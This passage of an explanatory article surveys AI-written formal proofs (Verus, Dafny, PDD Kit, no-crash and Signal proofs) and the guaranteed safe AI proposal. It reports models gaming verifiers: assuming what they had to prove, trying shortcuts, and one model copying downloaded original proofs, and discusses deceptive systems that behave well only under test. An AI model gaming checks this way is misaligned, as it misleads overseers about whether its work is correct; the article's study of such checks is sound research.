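The trained model proved 49% of the 560 tasks at $0.61 each, while Sonnet 4.5 proved 54% at $39.24 each. Both models had at least 100 attempts per task and neither worked as an agent, so the 54% is not comparable with the 81% above. On these system tasks, training on only the small set of agent records worked better than training on only the millions of programs (41% against 20%). On Verus-Bench, training on only the programs worked better (84% against 58%).

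*KVerus* (2026) presents a tool for working with whole repositories. It proved 183 of 359 tasks, or 51%, across two systems and a set of mathematical specifications. Without its lemma component, it proved only 7 tasks on one of the systems instead of 52, so finding the right lemma still matters a great deal in a large project. The 51% is probably not a limit on what AI can prove, since KVerus proved 50 of 89 tasks from a memory allocator, while Sonnet 4.5 proved 90% of the 89 memory-allocator tasks in *VeruSAGE*. KVerus's developers also reran AutoVerus on Verus-Bench and got 87 proofs instead of 137, so scores from different setups should be compared with care.

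### Harder tests in late 2026

The benchmark of 849 system tasks is now nearly solved. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 93.9%, at an average cost of $13.65 per task. The tasks do include the statements of the helper lemmas, which show the model how a person divided up the proof. But when Yang, Neamtu and colleagues removed those lemmas from 30 storage tasks, the number Sonnet 4.5 solved fell only from 18 to 16.

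Silva and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took 819 functions and theorems from six verified Rust projects and removed the supporting proofs in stages, called levels. At the first level, one lemma lacks a proof, and at the last, the model has no supporting lemmas. With a limit of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol completed the last level for 52 of 60 sampled targets, but it could reliably solve only about 35% of all the levels. The figures differ so much because a few very long proofs account for most of the levels. The eight targets it failed to complete have at least 86 levels each.

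The longest proof in the test shows that four Kubernetes controllers sharing a cluster are safe and eventually settle into a stable state. It has 894 levels, but GPT-6 Sol reliably reached only level 23. The $5 budget was part of the problem, since 88 of the model's 107 failed attempts ended when the money ran out. The successful proofs restated only 11% of the removed lemmas, so the model mostly devised its own proofs.

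Concurrent programs, in which several threads share data, are another gap. The *VeruSAGE* benchmark leaves out some of the Verus features they depend on. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed individual proofs from concurrent code, and four coding agents using GPT-5.6 Luna restored 75–85% of them. When all the selected proofs in a module were missing, the agents repaired only 29–47% of the modules. The full-module tasks reused the gaps from the individual tasks, and the agents had 20 minutes per task, so much of the difficulty seems to come from making many repairs together.

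Better models still need a check like Lynette's. Without a checker, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of the *VeruSAGE* tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 7%, for example by assuming what they had to prove. Telling the models to run a checker brought the rate below 1.5% for every model. In 13% of its attempts in the *SeVerus* experiments, GPT-6 Sol tried a shortcut that Verus alone would have accepted. In 67 of the 72 attempts that the checker flagged, it then replaced the shortcut with a real proof. In 11 attempts from an earlier run with internet access, it had downloaded the original projects and copied their proofs. The researchers discarded that run and cut off internet access, because copied proofs pass both Verus and the checker.

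## What a verified program guarantees, and what it offers guaranteed safe AI

In November 2026, Microsoft Research and GitHub Next, a research group at Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, published a prototype that connects all the steps from request to proof. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) presents it as a way for teams to trust code from AI agents without reading every line. PDD stands for proof-driven development, in which people review what the software should do and Verus checks that the code does it.

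### From an agreed intent to a proof

In PDD Kit, an AI assistant first reads the existing code, asks the team what they want, and records the answers in a plain-language document called an intent artifact, which two people must approve. The assistant turns the parts it can formalize into a Verus specification and writes informal specifications for the rest. After a coding agent writes the code, Verus checks it against the formal specification, tests cover the parts the team has to trust without proof, and a language model looks for gaps. Gaps go back to the coding agent, and contradictions in the specification go back to the team. Each result has a label showing whether it rests on a proof or on tests.

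The developers tried PDD Kit on Pet Store, a demonstration shop written in Rust, and proved that its login logic meets the specification. Verus also exposed existing bugs in the code, according to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of Microsoft Research's blog post. The summary doesn't describe the bugs. The developer reviewed only the intent, not each line of the generated code.

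That proof leaves out much of what a login depends on. GitHub Next lists third-party cryptography libraries and user interfaces among the things a proof cannot cover, and a login page normally uses both. The example is also only one feature of a demonstration shop, so it is weak evidence about large applications.

GitHub Next's example of a stated intent is "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is the credential a user holds after logging in. In simplified notation, one possible Verus version is:

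```
fn login(username, password) -> token
    ensures token.is_admin ==> account(username).is_admin
```

This is a faithful translation, but it doesn't mention the password. A function that gives an admin token to anyone who types an administrator's username would pass, and a function that never gives out admin tokens would too. The team would need to add rules about passwords and about who must be let in. These rules are easy to forget because everyone takes them for granted.

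### How a verified program can still be wrong

GitHub Next calls it "vibe verification" when a model writes its own specification and then proves it. Such a model tends to choose statements that are easy to verify and rule out almost nothing. GitHub Next considers passing verification against the wrong specification worse than not verifying at all, because the result looks like assurance.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how little passing verification can guarantee about a program. They reproduced a 2025 method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny that is compiled to Python once verified. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three sets of coding exercises.

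| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition used a definition from the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Programs that passed the exercise's tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved basic properties of these programs, such as termination, but nothing about whether their answers were right. The likely cause is the example in the prompt, a method with no postcondition followed by test cases written as `expect` statements. During verification, Dafny assumes that these statements hold, and it checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness,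 rather than the method itself.

The third row of the table is a less reliable guide to quality because it leaves out useful postconditions written directly in the code, such as `result == 2 * x`, and would include a named definition that is always true. Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than the others, by 6 to 14 percentage points, perhaps because the model added postconditions on harder problems.

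A system can require a specification and still get a bad one. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Their definition, `MaxCorrect`, accepts any result of at least 0, so a function that returns 0 for [5,3,7] passes the verifier.

Their own system, VCG, rejects any component whose postcondition does not use a definition from the specification. On two sets of Rust exercises it produced 2,625 fully verified programs, of which 353 (13%) failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. For one of the sets, the team also ran each postcondition on right and wrong outputs, much as Lahiri's completeness measure does, and checked the preconditions. Of the 1,316 verified programs in that set that had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed these checks. So a correct program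 often came with an inadequate specification. If someone later edits such a program, the verifier may accept a change that breaks it.

Preconditions can also be faulty. If no input can satisfy a function's precondition, Verus will accept any function body. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a similar error by an AI system that had to formalize a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

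Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing what AI cannot yet do alone. But they cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that language models wrote for Verus. PDD Kit relies on a model to look for gaps and two people to approve the intent. The two human reviewers in the Irvine study also missed weak specifications.

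Before relying on a proof, it is worth asking:

- Does every important function have a postcondition, and which wrong results would satisfy it? Trying a function that always returns the same value is a quick test.
- Can real inputs satisfy the precondition? Verus enforces it only in callers that it also verifies, so ordinary Rust code can break it.
- Does the proof contain `assume` statements, functions whose bodies the verifier ignores, or Dafny's `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}` attributes, which bypass proof obligations?
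- Which parts of the program does the proof leave out, and how good are the tests for them?
- Which compiler, libraries and hardware does the result depend on?

### Two much larger proofs

One way around the specification problem is to prove a property that almost every program should satisfy. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes programs, meaning it feeds them huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make them crash.

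The team converted the existing fuzzing tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points where a test passes data to a library. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs take up about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

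The guarantee that the library never crashes is narrower than a full specification, because the library could still misread a file. Unlike a Verus proof, it doesn't require trusting the compiler, because Claude proved properties of the compiled machine code. It does depend on Rocq, the converted tests, and mathematical models of Linux and the RISC-V processor. The proofs don't cover the same library compiled for an Intel or Arm chip, because the machine code is different.

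Google DeepMind worked on a property that is much harder to state. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that its AlphaProof Code agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The Lean proofs are over three million lines long according to DeepMind's summary, and more than six million according to press reports. Human experts decided what the agents should prove. People then had to review only about 1% of the codebase, according to Schock (2026) in *AlphaProof Code*.

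The team also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of the code. Schock reports that in both cases the agents proved the altered version insecure. This is good evidence that the specification is not empty, because an empty one could not distinguish the two versions.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library. Anyone relying on the proof must trust the experts' definition of security, the model of the machine instructions, and Lean. Security proofs for encryption also usually assume that an attacker cannot solve certain mathematical problems.

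### What guaranteed safe AI asks for

All these proofs concern software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes seeking comparable guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. It argues that tests alone cannot provide them, because testers may miss a serious failure and a deceptive system may behave well only when it detects a test. The paper uses "guaranteed safe AI" to mean a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

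Microsoft's work covers these components unevenly:

| Component | What Microsoft's work supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Preconditions, and the known rules of Rust and Dafny | People, machines and the physical world |
| Safety specification | Postconditions, and ways to test them | A definition of harm |
| Verifier | Verus and Dafny, with language models to write the proofs | Proofs about how a neural network behaves |

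The verifier is the closest match. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a formal proof is level 9. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read, which an SMT solver's proof rarely is.

Dalrymple and colleagues connect guaranteed safe AI to verified software in general. One of their examples is an AI system that translates C into Rust and proves the two programs equivalent. In that case, the world model consists only of the program's preconditions and a description of what an attacker can do. Another is an AI engineer that replaces old infrastructure software with verified versions. Their paper's main text cites Leino, who created Dafny, on traditional verification, but does not discuss Microsoft's work with language models.

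Microsoft Research says its Verus project aims for faster and cheaper verification of realistic systems, and GitHub Next wants teams to be able to trust agents' code. Neither description mentions guaranteed safe AI. However, Clark Barrett of Stanford co-wrote both *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the paper on VeriStruct, the Verus system that Lahiri and Lu helped develop.

### Accepting code from an untrusted model

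The work matters to guaranteed safe AI mainly because people can rely on a proof instead of trusting whoever wrote the code. Code that passes a sound verifier has the specified property even if the model that wrote it is trying to deceive its users. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand only the checker, not the system or its proof. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, but the *VeruSAGE* results show that models can now do much of the search.

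Verus falls short of that ideal because its users must trust both Verus and Z3, which are far larger than a few hundred lines. They also need a tool such as Lynette to block `assume` and changes to the specification, and models have tried such shortcuts without any instruction to deceive. A model trying to get past the verifier would have more places to look for a flaw than it would in a minimal checker.

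Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training the proof-writing model only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover, which would leave it little scope to seek power. Microsoft's best results come from general models such as Claude, so they do not show whether a model restricted in this way would be good enough.

A proof about a program also guarantees nothing about the model that wrote it. An agent could write a correct login function and delete somebody's files in the process. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a partial solution in 2023, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarize. It would replace a neural network, or important parts of it, with ordinary software that a verifier can check. AI could write this software or extract it from what a network has learned. This approach would use Microsoft's methods directly, but only for tasks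 that ordinary software can do well.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that real-world harm is hard to specify and model. A login function has a few inputs and a clear criterion for success, whereas the effects of an AI system's advice depend on who follows it and what else happens. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. They write that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, and that people would still disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for that measure.

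Proponents of guaranteed safe AI suggest that AI can help write specifications, for example by finding cases in which two candidate specifications differ. TiCoder already does something similar when it asks users about a test that some candidate programs pass and others fail. But this works only if the user knows the right answer, and people often disagree about what counts as harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps within the model, then the system will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. When ε is 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs an extremely accurate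 model. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which may be as hard as building the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it could predict the world well, which would mean that an accurate world model is possible. However, that model might exist only inside a neural network, in a form nobody can inspect. They accept that a model of human behavior may not be both accurate and understandable. They propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. If the range is wide, the system may be able to do very little.

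Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down does not make them easier to get right.

The case is stronger for narrow guarantees, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider useful even if the most ambitious proposals fail. Their examples, drawn from Tegmark and Omohundro, include AI chips that work only in permitted places and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. PDD Kit's Pet Store proof is a small step towards such a machine. But it covers only the login logic, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs that also cover the processors, memory and sensors.
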